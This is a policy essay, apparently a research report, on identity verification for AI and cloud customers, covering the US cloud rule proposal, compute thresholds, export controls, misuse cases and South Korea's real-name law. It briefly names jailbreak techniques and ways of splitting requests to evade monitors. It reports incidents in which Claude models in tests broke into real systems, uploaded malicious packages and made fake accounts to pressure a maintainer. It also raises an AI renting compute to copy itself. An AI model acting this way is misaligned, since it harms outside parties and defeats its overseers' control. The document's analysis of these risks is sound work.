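The limit on reusing an ID, meant to stop one person from running many accounts, also blocked honest customers. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a developer verified his personal account first and then could not verify his business account, which was older than ChatGPT and needed the newest models. OpenAI's support staff told him to use another ID or wait 90 days. OpenAI has since said that nobody can manually override a result and that it will not give more details about a decision, although some applicants may be able to retry or appeal.

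### No published results

Neither company seems to have published how many people it has asked for identification, how many failed, or how many of those who failed were honest customers. Nor have they said how many fraudulent accounts the checks caught, or how many applicants for vetted access they turned down. Anthropic found the 24,000 accounts in its February report by other means, before it introduced the check for ordinary users, so that figure does not show how many accounts the check caught.

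The only figure for the scale of the recent bans is weak. Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) reports that Ivan Kopylov, an engineer at the Russian company MWS AI, told the news agency TASS that up to 90% of active Claude accounts in Russia might have faced restrictions, ranging from a request for ID to a complete block. Kopylov does not have access to Anthropic's records, and his estimate covers only Russia, where accounts were already prohibited.

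Anthropic and OpenAI have some reason to keep secret what triggers a check, since a detailed account would help people avoid one. They could still publish the number of people they asked to verify their identity, the number who failed or gave up, and the share of appeals that succeeded, without telling a proxy service anything useful. GAO reported totals of this kind for the linked logs of cold medicine sales.

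## Government identity rules for cloud computing and AI accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose which users to check. The US government has also tried to make technology companies identify their customers, starting with companies that rent out servers. Its main proposal has been pending since January 2024. Export controls on AI chips and models have already forced companies to learn some of the same information about their customers.

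### Hackers on rented servers

The proposal covers infrastructure as a service, which means renting out processing power, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. A hacker abroad can rent an American server, steal data with it, and then move to another. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules making American providers verify their foreign customers' identities. According to the order, hackers switched servers and destroyed evidence before investigators could get records through legal process. The order was a response to this recurring problem rather than to a single attack, and its main purpose was to help trace the hackers.

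In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the Department of Commerce asked the public how to carry out the order and received 21 comments. Providers normally required an email address and a payment method but had no common standard. Many commenters supported keeping better records, while some warned that capable hackers would evade an identity check.

President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023 added that cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models, and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services checked customers too. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal covering both this order and the earlier one.

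### What providers would have had to do

If a programmer in Denmark wanted to rent a server from an American company, the company would have to get her name, address, payment details, email address and phone number, and find out where she will use the server. It would also log the IP addresses from which she manages the server, with the date and time, and then verify her identity with documents, by other means, or both.

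| | American bank rule | Cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the firm verifies | Everyone who opens an account | Foreign customers and foreign owners of customers |
| Identification number | Required | Not required |
| Standard | "Reasonable belief" that the firm knows who the customer is | The same |
| Records | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |

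The Bureau left out identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome. A provider that could not verify a customer could refuse the account, restrict it or monitor it more closely. It would also need a way to help honest customers who failed verification.

Ana, the Portuguese customer in the bank example, would not have to prove who she was, because the proposal counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, along with citizens, permanent residents and American companies. Providers would have to ask every customer for enough information to tell whether they were a US person, so foreign hackers would have an obvious reason to pose as one. The proposal, listed in the AGORA database of AI policies as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would require providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to check such claims but let them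 choose their own methods.

Providers would also have to check any company with a foreign beneficial owner, even an American one. "Beneficial owner" was defined as it is for the federal register of company owners. American companies are now exempt from that register, so a provider today would rely largely on what the company told it.

When a foreign company resells American servers, the provider may know only the reseller, so it may be unable to tell US investigators who is using the servers. The proposal would require the reseller to run identity checks equivalent to the provider's. Once a provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix its problems, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

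Providers would also report each year how many customers they had, which foreign companies resold their services, and how many foreign customers they had not verified.

### Reports on AI training, and the exemption

Providers would have to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The requirement would not cover American customers. Providers would disclose the training run and the customer's contact details, payment details and IP addresses. A provider that deliberately ignored the signs would count as knowing. The Bureau planned to set the technical conditions for a reportable model later, perhaps including the amount of computing power, and to update them as the technology changed.

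A provider could earn an exemption from the identity checks by running a strong program against abuse. It would have to list warning signs, monitor accounts for them, and respond, for example by suspending an account or calling the police. The Bureau would also consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared data with other providers. Exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

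This exemption would let providers monitor what customers do instead of verifying who they are. Monitoring can work well for detecting abuse, and Anthropic found the distillation networks by comparing accounts. It is less useful for tracing the people responsible, which was the reason for the 2021 order, because a provider that closes a hacker's account within an hour may still be unable to tell the police who the hacker is.

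### Where the proposal stands

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Bureau that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm companies, users' privacy and national security. In the 2021 comment round, other commenters objected to a power to restrict accounts from particular countries, saying that foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere. If suspects moved too, American investigators would lose the email addresses and payment records they can get now.

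The Bureau does not seem to have issued a final rule. AGORA lists the document as proposed and not enacted. The Bureau classed the rule as significant, so the White House must review it before publication. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, a government list of rules awaiting that review in early December 2026, includes only one Bureau rule submitted since late July, which concerns equipment for separating lithium isotopes.

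The 2023 order on AI, which called for the reports on AI training and the reseller checks, is also no longer in force. The checks on foreign customers are based on the 2021 order, so the Bureau could still finish that part of the rule. However, the registration rule for ammonium nitrate shows how long a rule can remain a proposal.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

A few months before the Bureau published its proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checking far fewer customers. Under its scheme, the government would require checks on anyone buying enough computing power to train one of the most capable AI models.

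Egan and Heim were concerned partly about a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but nothing stopped a Chinese company from renting the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting, which they thought would take business from American providers and push China to develop its own supply. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut it off at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip after export.

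Their threshold would be based on the total number of calculations a customer buys. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert chip-hours into calculations. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips would do about 8 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is about eight times the 10²⁵ that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives as an example of a threshold from regulatory proposals. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $43 million.

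Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold, look for fraud, and report customers who match profiles the government considers high-risk. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could make providers refuse companies on its export blacklist. Egan and Heim also thought providers would need to cooperate to prevent evasion. Otherwise, a developer could split its purchases among several providers and stay under the threshold at each, as smurfs did at pharmacies before states linked the logs.

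Egan and Heim also considered that an AI system might try to rent computing power to copy itself. Checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity could stop it.

### Why large customers are easier to check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the case for this approach. It focuses on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so a thorough check adds little to the bill. If investigating a customer's owners and plans costs $10,000, checking 200 such customers would cost $2 million. Checking 100 million chatbot users in the same way would cost $1 trillion, so a chatbot company has to settle for something like a passport photo and a selfie.

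Large customers are few and easy to notice. A provider can use billing and technical data to estimate how much computing a customer has used, and probably whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one, without reading any code. It usually can't tell what data went into the training. Chemical suppliers were likewise easier to control than buyers of cold medicine because there were fewer of them.

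Thresholds on computing use can't single out harmful requests that need little computing. A chatbot user asking for attack code may use no more computing than one asking for help with homework. Egan and Heim's proposal excludes running models for users, and Heim and colleagues excluded services that provide ready-made models. The Bureau's proposal would not cover ordinary chatbot subscriptions either, because subscribers can't install software of their choice.

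A threshold would also do little about the hackers who prompted the 2021 order, since they can work from small servers. The Bureau's proposal therefore had to cover every foreign customer, including those on free trials. It combined two quite different problems, hacking and the training of large models, and a government can concentrate on a few buyers only for the second.

Even there, the advantage may shrink. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would subject more customers to the checks. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with looser rules. They want the checks to cover American customers and technology companies that train models in their own data centers, where there may be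 no outside seller to notice what they are doing.

These papers use finance as a model. Egan and Heim draw lessons from its "mature" customer checks, Heim and colleagues cite anti-money-laundering rules as a precedent for making private firms help enforce the law, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* bases its framework partly on those rules. Experience in banking shows that firms can check customers on a huge scale and that the resulting records help investigators, but it provides little evidence of how much crime the checks prevent.

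### Export controls on rented chips

The government has since responded to the gap that Egan and Heim described, mostly through export law. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a warning to the Bureau's know-your-customer guidance about helping companies from most foreign countries train advanced models, as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* records. The Bureau never enforced the rule.

A chip export rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January went further by requiring exporters to certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. Exporters must also list any remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is.

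The broadest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Chip exporters need a license to supply overseas data centers that provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers must investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. The rule does not count commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

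According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau applies the threshold to the total processing power that a data center provides to all such customers, so ten small Chinese customers can count as much as one large one. It also adds up separate sites if they share work as a single network. Customers could still spread their purchases across unconnected data centers with different owners. Data centers already over the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

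The November rule is much closer to Egan and Heim's idea than to the Bureau's 2024 proposal. It covers large amounts of computing and depends on where a company and its parent are headquartered, so a data center need not collect every employee's passport. The rule is too recent for there to be evidence of any effect.

### The ban on foreign users of two Claude models

The June 2026 ban that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 applied export controls to finished AI models. In practice, it created a duty to know which users were foreign, whether or not it prescribed a check, because a company cannot otherwise serve Americans while excluding foreigners.

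How hard it is to obey such a ban depends on who counts as foreign. If the test is location, as it largely was in the 2024 cloud proposal, a company can get most cases right from IP addresses and payment details, although users can hide their location with a VPN. If the test is citizenship, those data are unreliable. An American studying in Paris would look foreign, and Ana in Florida would look American. A driver's license doesn't prove citizenship either, since many noncitizens have one. The company would need passports or birth certificates from ordinary users, and some citizens have neither at hand.

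Rules about users are also difficult to apply when the customer is a business. An American company that uses Claude through the API may have employees abroad, or build Claude into an app that people in other countries use. Anthropic can comply with a rule about companies by checking where the customer is headquartered, but a rule about users would make it depend on its customers to check their own users.

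## What identity checks could do against misuse of AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published results on identity checks, so an estimate of what the checks could do has to start from the people they are supposed to stop. Identity checks could reduce harm through refusal, deterrence, detection or tracing. Which of these works against a particular misuser depends mainly on whether that person can show a genuine document and whether another model would serve just as well.

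### Individuals, governments and rival companies

A lone novice who wants help making a weapon will often have a valid passport and no police record, as Breivik did, so an identity check alone would not stop him. It might deter him if he expects the company to pass his name to the police, but not if he plans to die in the attack. The check would be most useful if someone noticed him in time, which a chatbot company is better placed to do than a fertilizer dealer because it can read his requests instead of guessing from a purchase. If the company's software flags the conversation, the police can use his verified name to find him. A throwaway email address may not be enough to identify him, although payment details often would be.

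It is uncertain how much a novice would gain from a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. If models add little to what novices can do, checking their identities prevents little harm. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

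Fraudsters mostly want a model that writes well. Scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A request to make a friendly message sound natural looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a shy person on a dating site, so a company has to detect scams from patterns across messages and accounts. A name on file could deter a fraudster or help to trace him if he lives where the police would act on it. But he can easily switch to another model, because this kind of editing doesn't require the best one.

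Identity checks should work best against a banned user who tries to return. Without a check, he may need only a new email address. If the company allows only one account per ID, he can't reuse his own passport and has to borrow someone else's for every attempt. Banned users do come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports a ban on new accounts linked to a Russian influence operation that the company had written about a year earlier, in October 2024. The operators, who appeared to be a marketing company, had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. A ban at one company doesn't apply at others. AI companies could share lists of banned people, but then a mistaken ban would shut an honest user out at all of them.

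State-backed groups can pass almost any identity check, because a government can issue real passports in invented names. Their members have little fear of arrest at home, so a verified name would neither deter them nor help much in tracing them. A company can still detect these groups from their behavior. It could also refuse documents from certain countries, which would force the groups to find foreign documents or recruits, but intelligence services have long experience of finding both.

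Identity checks could plausibly slow distillation down. A company that wants to distill a rival's model needs a large number of answers from it, and the campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000 accounts. If each account had required a different person's ID and each person had charged $50, the IDs would have cost $1.2 million, which a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run could afford. But organizing 24,000 people would be harder than paying them, and after each ban the company would need to find another person instead of another email address. Distillers also have fewer alternatives than other misusers, because they gain less from copying a weaker model.

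### The research center in Latin America

Influence operations often need people who look local, and anyone who can recruit such people can probably use their identities too. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation, which its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls Dark Clark. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operators set up a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and they seemed to control it through a fabricated identity, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They recruited researchers in the region, who apparently worked in good faith without knowing who employed them.

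OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators used VPNs. If OpenAI had checked every account and refused Russian passports, it would have stopped operators who had no other document. But these operators had honest local employees with genuine papers. Nothing suggests that the employees opened the ChatGPT accounts, but one of them could have verified an account for the center in a few minutes, thinking it was for ordinary office work. In some ways an unwitting employee would be more useful to the operators than a paid straw buyer, because he would not know he had anything to confess.

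What the operators typed exposed them. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one event took place. After a Polish report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. In other reports, the operators took credit for things they had not done.

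An identity check that drove these operators off ChatGPT might therefore have deprived OpenAI of the evidence it used to expose them. It also would not have stopped most of their work, because AI-generated material was a minority of the workload and the center's employees seem to have produced much of what it published. OpenAI thought the operation closely resembled those from before AI, with some steps made easier.

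OpenAI also banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to NBC News, as cited by NPR. OpenAI could have verified only whoever was polishing the text. Editors were better placed to check identities, because an editor who insisted on a video call with each new contributor might have noticed that several of them were the same person.

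### The case for checking users

The best argument for identity checks is that they would let companies offer useful but dangerous capabilities to some people instead of to nobody. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two ways to do this. A company could offer the public a restricted model and give approved users the full one through a separate, secured connection. Or it could give everyone the full model and check for permission only when a request draws on a dual-use capability, one that serves both defenders and attackers.

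Under the second arrangement, software detects sensitive requests and blocks them unless the user has passed a review. Most people would never encounter the check. Because it works outside the model, a user who tricks the model into ignoring its training would still have to get past it. However, a user who disguises a sensitive request well enough would never trigger the check.

Shah and colleagues describe a review in which applicants would submit a statement of intended use, much as researchers submit plans for dual-use experiments to a review board. The company would check the applicant's ID, look at their past queries and search for bad press about them. Afterward it would monitor whether their queries still matched the stated purpose. A novice with a genuine passport should fail this kind of review, though they would pass an ID check alone. Shah and colleagues also cite US guidance for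 companies that make DNA to order, which recommends verifying that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.

Vetted defenders who get the strongest tools early also gain time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a model anyone can download turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for six releases at about $1,000 each. Software makers therefore need to find flaws and ship repairs faster, and a vetted access program lets them use a better model than most attackers have.

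Checks would also strengthen companies' existing measures, because a ban or a one-account limit would apply to a person instead of an email address. Investigators could ask for a name instead of following a trail of VPNs and prepaid cards. Shah and colleagues point out that societies prevent severe harm partly because the threat of punishment makes it unappealing, and that AI might weaken this threat by helping offenders evade surveillance. A verified name would restore some of the risk of getting caught.

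The paper describes an approach but does not measure how well vetting works. Google DeepMind also develops AI models, so it has a commercial interest in finding a way to offer their riskier capabilities.

### How much misuse a check could prevent

A rough estimate multiplies three shares:

Share of misuse prevented = coverage × identity barrier × lack of a substitute

Coverage is the share of misuse that happens on services that check identity. The identity barrier is the share of misusers on those services who can neither pass the check nor borrow someone else's identity. Lack of a substitute is the share of people stopped by the check who have no adequate alternative.

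Suppose the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which are illustrative because nobody has published real figures. The check would then prevent 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9% of misuse. This is well below any single share because a misuser escapes if any one of the three conditions fails.

In this example, improving the identity barrier would help most because it is the smallest of the three shares. If nobody could pass or borrow an identity, the check would prevent 30% of misuse, compared with 18% if every substitute were removed and 15% with perfect coverage. The ranking is the same for smaller improvements. Adding 0.1 to the identity barrier yields 12%, compared with 10.8% for substitutes and 10.5% for coverage. A company would therefore gain more from making identities harder to borrow than from extending a weak check to more users. Reviewing the applicant's work and purpose might raise the identity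 barrier from 0.3 to 0.8, which would bring the result to 24%.

What identity checks could do depends on the kind of misuser. In the table, coverage stays at 0.6, and the other shares are guesses based on the reasoning above.

| Misuser | Identity barrier | Lack of a substitute | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Ordinary fraudster | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.9% |
| Returning banned user | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14.4% |
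| State-backed group | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.8% |
| Distilling company | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10.8% |
| Influence operation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6% |

Even a perfect identity barrier would prevent only 3% of the fraud in this table, because nearly all the fraudsters could use something else. For distillers and state-backed groups, the main problem is borrowed or invented identities rather than better substitutes.

The estimate leaves out people who could have passed a check but were deterred by it, and offenders the police catch because of the records. It also counts all misuse equally, although stopping one state-backed group could matter more than stopping a thousand fraudsters. The shares also depend on each other. Someone who cannot borrow a passport probably has fewer friends and less money, and may also find it harder to set up another model. The people a check stops should therefore be more likely to lack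 a substitute than misusers in general.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

The most important substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account. These models now trail the best public ones by a matter of months, though estimates differ.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months for the period from January 2026.

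The gap may be wider for cyberattacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rated the open-weight GLM-5.3 about level with the best proprietary models of March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. Barry's estimate also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with older proprietary models on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks. In the main simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

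| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to be catching up. AISI does not predict that they will match the large jump it saw in proprietary models' hacking ability in April 2026.

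An identity check only delays a misuser who can wait a few months for an open-weight model with the same capability. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, but it cannot last much longer than open-weight developers take to reproduce the capability.

Open-weight models can also be more convenient for misusers, because a developer cannot monitor or ban people who run its model on their own computers. In its tests, AISI met little resistance from these models' safeguards and paid less to run them. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, and that its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks.

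Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware, which a lone novice is unlikely to own. But many companies rent access to these models, and a novice who is asked for ID by one company can try another. Governments could require all such companies to check their customers' identities, but that would not cover someone who rents an ordinary server abroad and installs the model there.

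Identity checks could affect the substitutes by slowing distillation. Anthropic accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of distilling Claude. If distillation contributed much to Kimi's abilities, slowing it would delay the open-weight models that novices and fraudsters could use instead. Outsiders don't know how much it contributed.

### How many lawful users a risk-triggered check would reach

A company that asks only suspicious users for ID spares most people the trouble, but it may still ask far more lawful users than malicious ones. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 990 malicious accounts and about 1 million lawful ones. These numbers are illustrative, and a real detector would probably do worse.

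| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 |
| Lawful | 99,999,000 | 999,990 |

The company would ask about a million lawful users for ID to reach 990 malicious ones. Only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be malicious, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. Malicious accounts are so rare that even a small error rate makes nearly all flags false.

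An ID check does not stop a culprit who can supply an ID. If the identity barrier is 0.3, as in the earlier example, 297 of the 990 culprits would fail the check and 693 would carry on as verified users. If 2% of lawful users also failed the check or gave up, the service would lose about 20,000 of them, or 67 for each culprit it stopped.

A second detector that costs more to run could reduce the number of people asked for ID. Shah and colleagues describe using small models to monitor all traffic and sending uncertain cases to a larger one. If the larger model checked only flagged accounts, caught 90% of the culprits and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the company would ask 891 culprits and about 10,000 lawful users for ID. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice they would tend to wrongly flag the same innocent users, such as novelists, so the improvement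 would be smaller.

Checking identity at sensitive requests could help more, because malicious users are much more common among people who want a dangerous capability than among people who want help with email. Suppose that 10,000 accounts request help with writing attack code, and 100 of them are malicious. The original detector would flag 99 culprits and 99 lawful users, so half of the people asked for ID would be culprits. This is a good reason to limit identity checks to sensitive requests, as vetted access programs do.

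### Refusals and monitoring

AI companies have two other main defenses that don't require users to prove their identity. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor what users ask and what the models answer.

A model's refusals apply to every user from the first message, including people with genuine identity documents. But Shah and colleagues cite evidence that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer and leaves its knowledge in place. Users have found many ways around refusals, such as having the model play a character or hiding the harmful question inside a math problem. Stricter refusals also frustrate the security testers whom vetted access programs are meant to serve.

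Monitoring software can catch a harmful answer that the model failed to refuse, by reading the text or examining the model's internal activity, and human reviewers can look at difficult cases. The company can then end the conversation, remind the model that it should probably refuse, or pass the request to a weaker model. A user whose answer is wrongly blocked loses one reply, rather than the whole account they could lose by failing an ID check. A company can therefore justify blocking answers on weaker evidence than it would need to require a passport.

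Monitoring also depends much less on who the user is. It can detect a state-backed group with genuine passports or an influence operation with unwitting employees, as long as they type something revealing. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns by comparing accounts, and OpenAI learned about Dark Clark from the operators' own reports. I know of no published case in which a company first detected such an operation through an ID check.

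Monitoring is weaker against a user who divides a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, a technique that Shah and colleagues say companies should test their defenses against. Spreading the questions over several accounts can make the project harder to detect. The user might also spread them over several companies, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that misusers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. If a company limits each person to one account, all the questions he asks there end up in one history, where the pattern is easier to see. Linking pharmacies' logs had a similar effect, and the one-account limit has the same weakness, because the company cannot see what he asks elsewhere.

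Identity checks and monitoring are therefore mostly complements. A company needs monitoring to know whom to ban, and identity checks help keep that person from returning under a new name. If a company had to choose one, monitoring would be the better choice, because it is based on what people do and most of the misusers above can obtain an identity that passes the checks.

### Harm that starts with the model

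Identity checks are designed for cases where the user is the source of the danger. In several incidents in 2026, however, authorized users gave a model a legitimate task and the model caused the harm.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

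AISI had a similar incident in a July test of Claude Mythos 5, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). AISI reported no resulting harm.

Anthropic already knew who was running its tests, and AISI is a government institute, so stricter identity checks on either would have changed nothing. Shah and colleagues likewise distinguish misuse, in which a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For misalignment, they recommend treating the system like an employee who might be disloyal, by limiting its access and monitoring what it does. Monitoring helps against both problems, which is another reason to prioritize it over identity checks.

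In the AISI incident, an identity check might still have helped on the site hosting the software project. If the site had required proof of identity for new accounts, the model would have had trouble creating fake ones. But such a rule would also apply to every volunteer who wants to fix a bug.

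## What identity checks cost in privacy and access

Most of the burden of an identity check falls on lawful users, because nearly everyone a company asks for ID is honest. The closest measured precedent for linking online accounts to verified identities is a South Korean rule that applied to large websites from 2007 to 2012.

### South Korea's real-name rule

In 2005 a woman on a South Korean subway train refused to clean up after her dog, and a witness posted photographs of her. Within days strangers had identified her and were asking for information about her parents, as Cho and Kim recount in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. A series of such incidents around that time started the debate about verifying users, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English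 translation of a 2012 ruling. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, also mentions several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments. Parliament passed the verification rule in January 2007, and it took effect that July. A narrower rule had covered election websites since 2004, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*.

Websites had to verify anyone who wanted to post. Most hired a credit rating agency to compare the person's name with their state-assigned resident registration number. Readers saw only a nickname. The site had to keep the identity data until six months after the post came down, so it could have to keep the data indefinitely if the post stayed up. The rule first covered 35 sites. In January 2009 the government extended it to every site with more than 100,000 daily users, and the number rose to 153.

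Cho and Kim tested whether the rule reduced abuse. They collected two million posts from a political forum where people used nicknames, and measured the share that contained any of 34 swear words. That share fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after it. Over the same weeks of 2006 it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. The difference-in-differences estimate is (3.71 − 5.16) − (6.68 − 5.95) = −2.18 percentage points, a fall of about 37% from the level the 2006 trend would predict.

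That effect is larger than those found for most of the identity requirements in earlier sections, but it is uncertain. Cho and Kim also studied a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, and the share of posts with swear words there hardly changed in 2007. But it had fallen by 1.7 points over the same weeks in 2006 without any new law, so swings nearly as large as the estimated effect could happen by chance. Most large sites also already checked identities at sign-up before 2007, and their existing members did not have to do anything new. If the rule changed how those members wrote, it probably did so by reminding them that the police could find them.

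The regulator's own figures were less encouraging, with malicious comments making up 13.9% of forum posts in 2007 and falling by only 0.9 percentage points in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). Studies of a similar Chinese rule from 2017 had mixed results. Li and Hui found that it reduced piracy on three forums only briefly and increased it in the long run, while *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* reports that posts on an investment platform became more informative.

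The rule may also have discouraged lawful posting. On the nickname forum, daily posts fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, although about as many people took part as before. Six months later, posting was well above its old level, probably because of political events. On the portal Daum, comments clearly fell at first and seem to have kept falling, according to *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*.

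In 2011 hackers stole the personal information of about 35 million South Koreans, more than half the population. The rule required sites to keep identity data that many of them had no other need for. It was not the only reason so much data was there to steal, because large sites had collected registration numbers before the rule.

In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It found no evidence that abusive posts had fallen significantly. It noted that a culprit could use someone else's name and number, that Korean users were moving to foreign sites, and that foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all. The judges thought investigators could usually find culprits through IP addresses, and that the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

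The ruling did not end online identity checks. On the same day, the Court dismissed a challenge to a law that let investigators obtain users' names and identification numbers without a judge's approval, according to the campaign group PSPD's statement *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration*. In 2022 the Court upheld a real-name rule for public institutions' message boards by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

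### A name attached to private conversations

The South Korean regulator argued that the rule did not threaten privacy because it applied only to people who chose to publish something. That argument doesn't work for checks on AI accounts, because most people who write to a chatbot don't intend to publish anything.

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users in 2025 for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than said the same of email. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal questions. Respondents to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) said they had told AI systems about their sexuality, their health reports and things that nobody else knew.

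Tran and colleagues also asked each person to judge 30 invented cases in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Judgments did not detectably differ by recipient, whether a hospital or a technology company, or by purpose. People objected less if they had consented, or if the conversations were anonymous or had personal details removed. An identity check adds to the account one of the details people most want removed.

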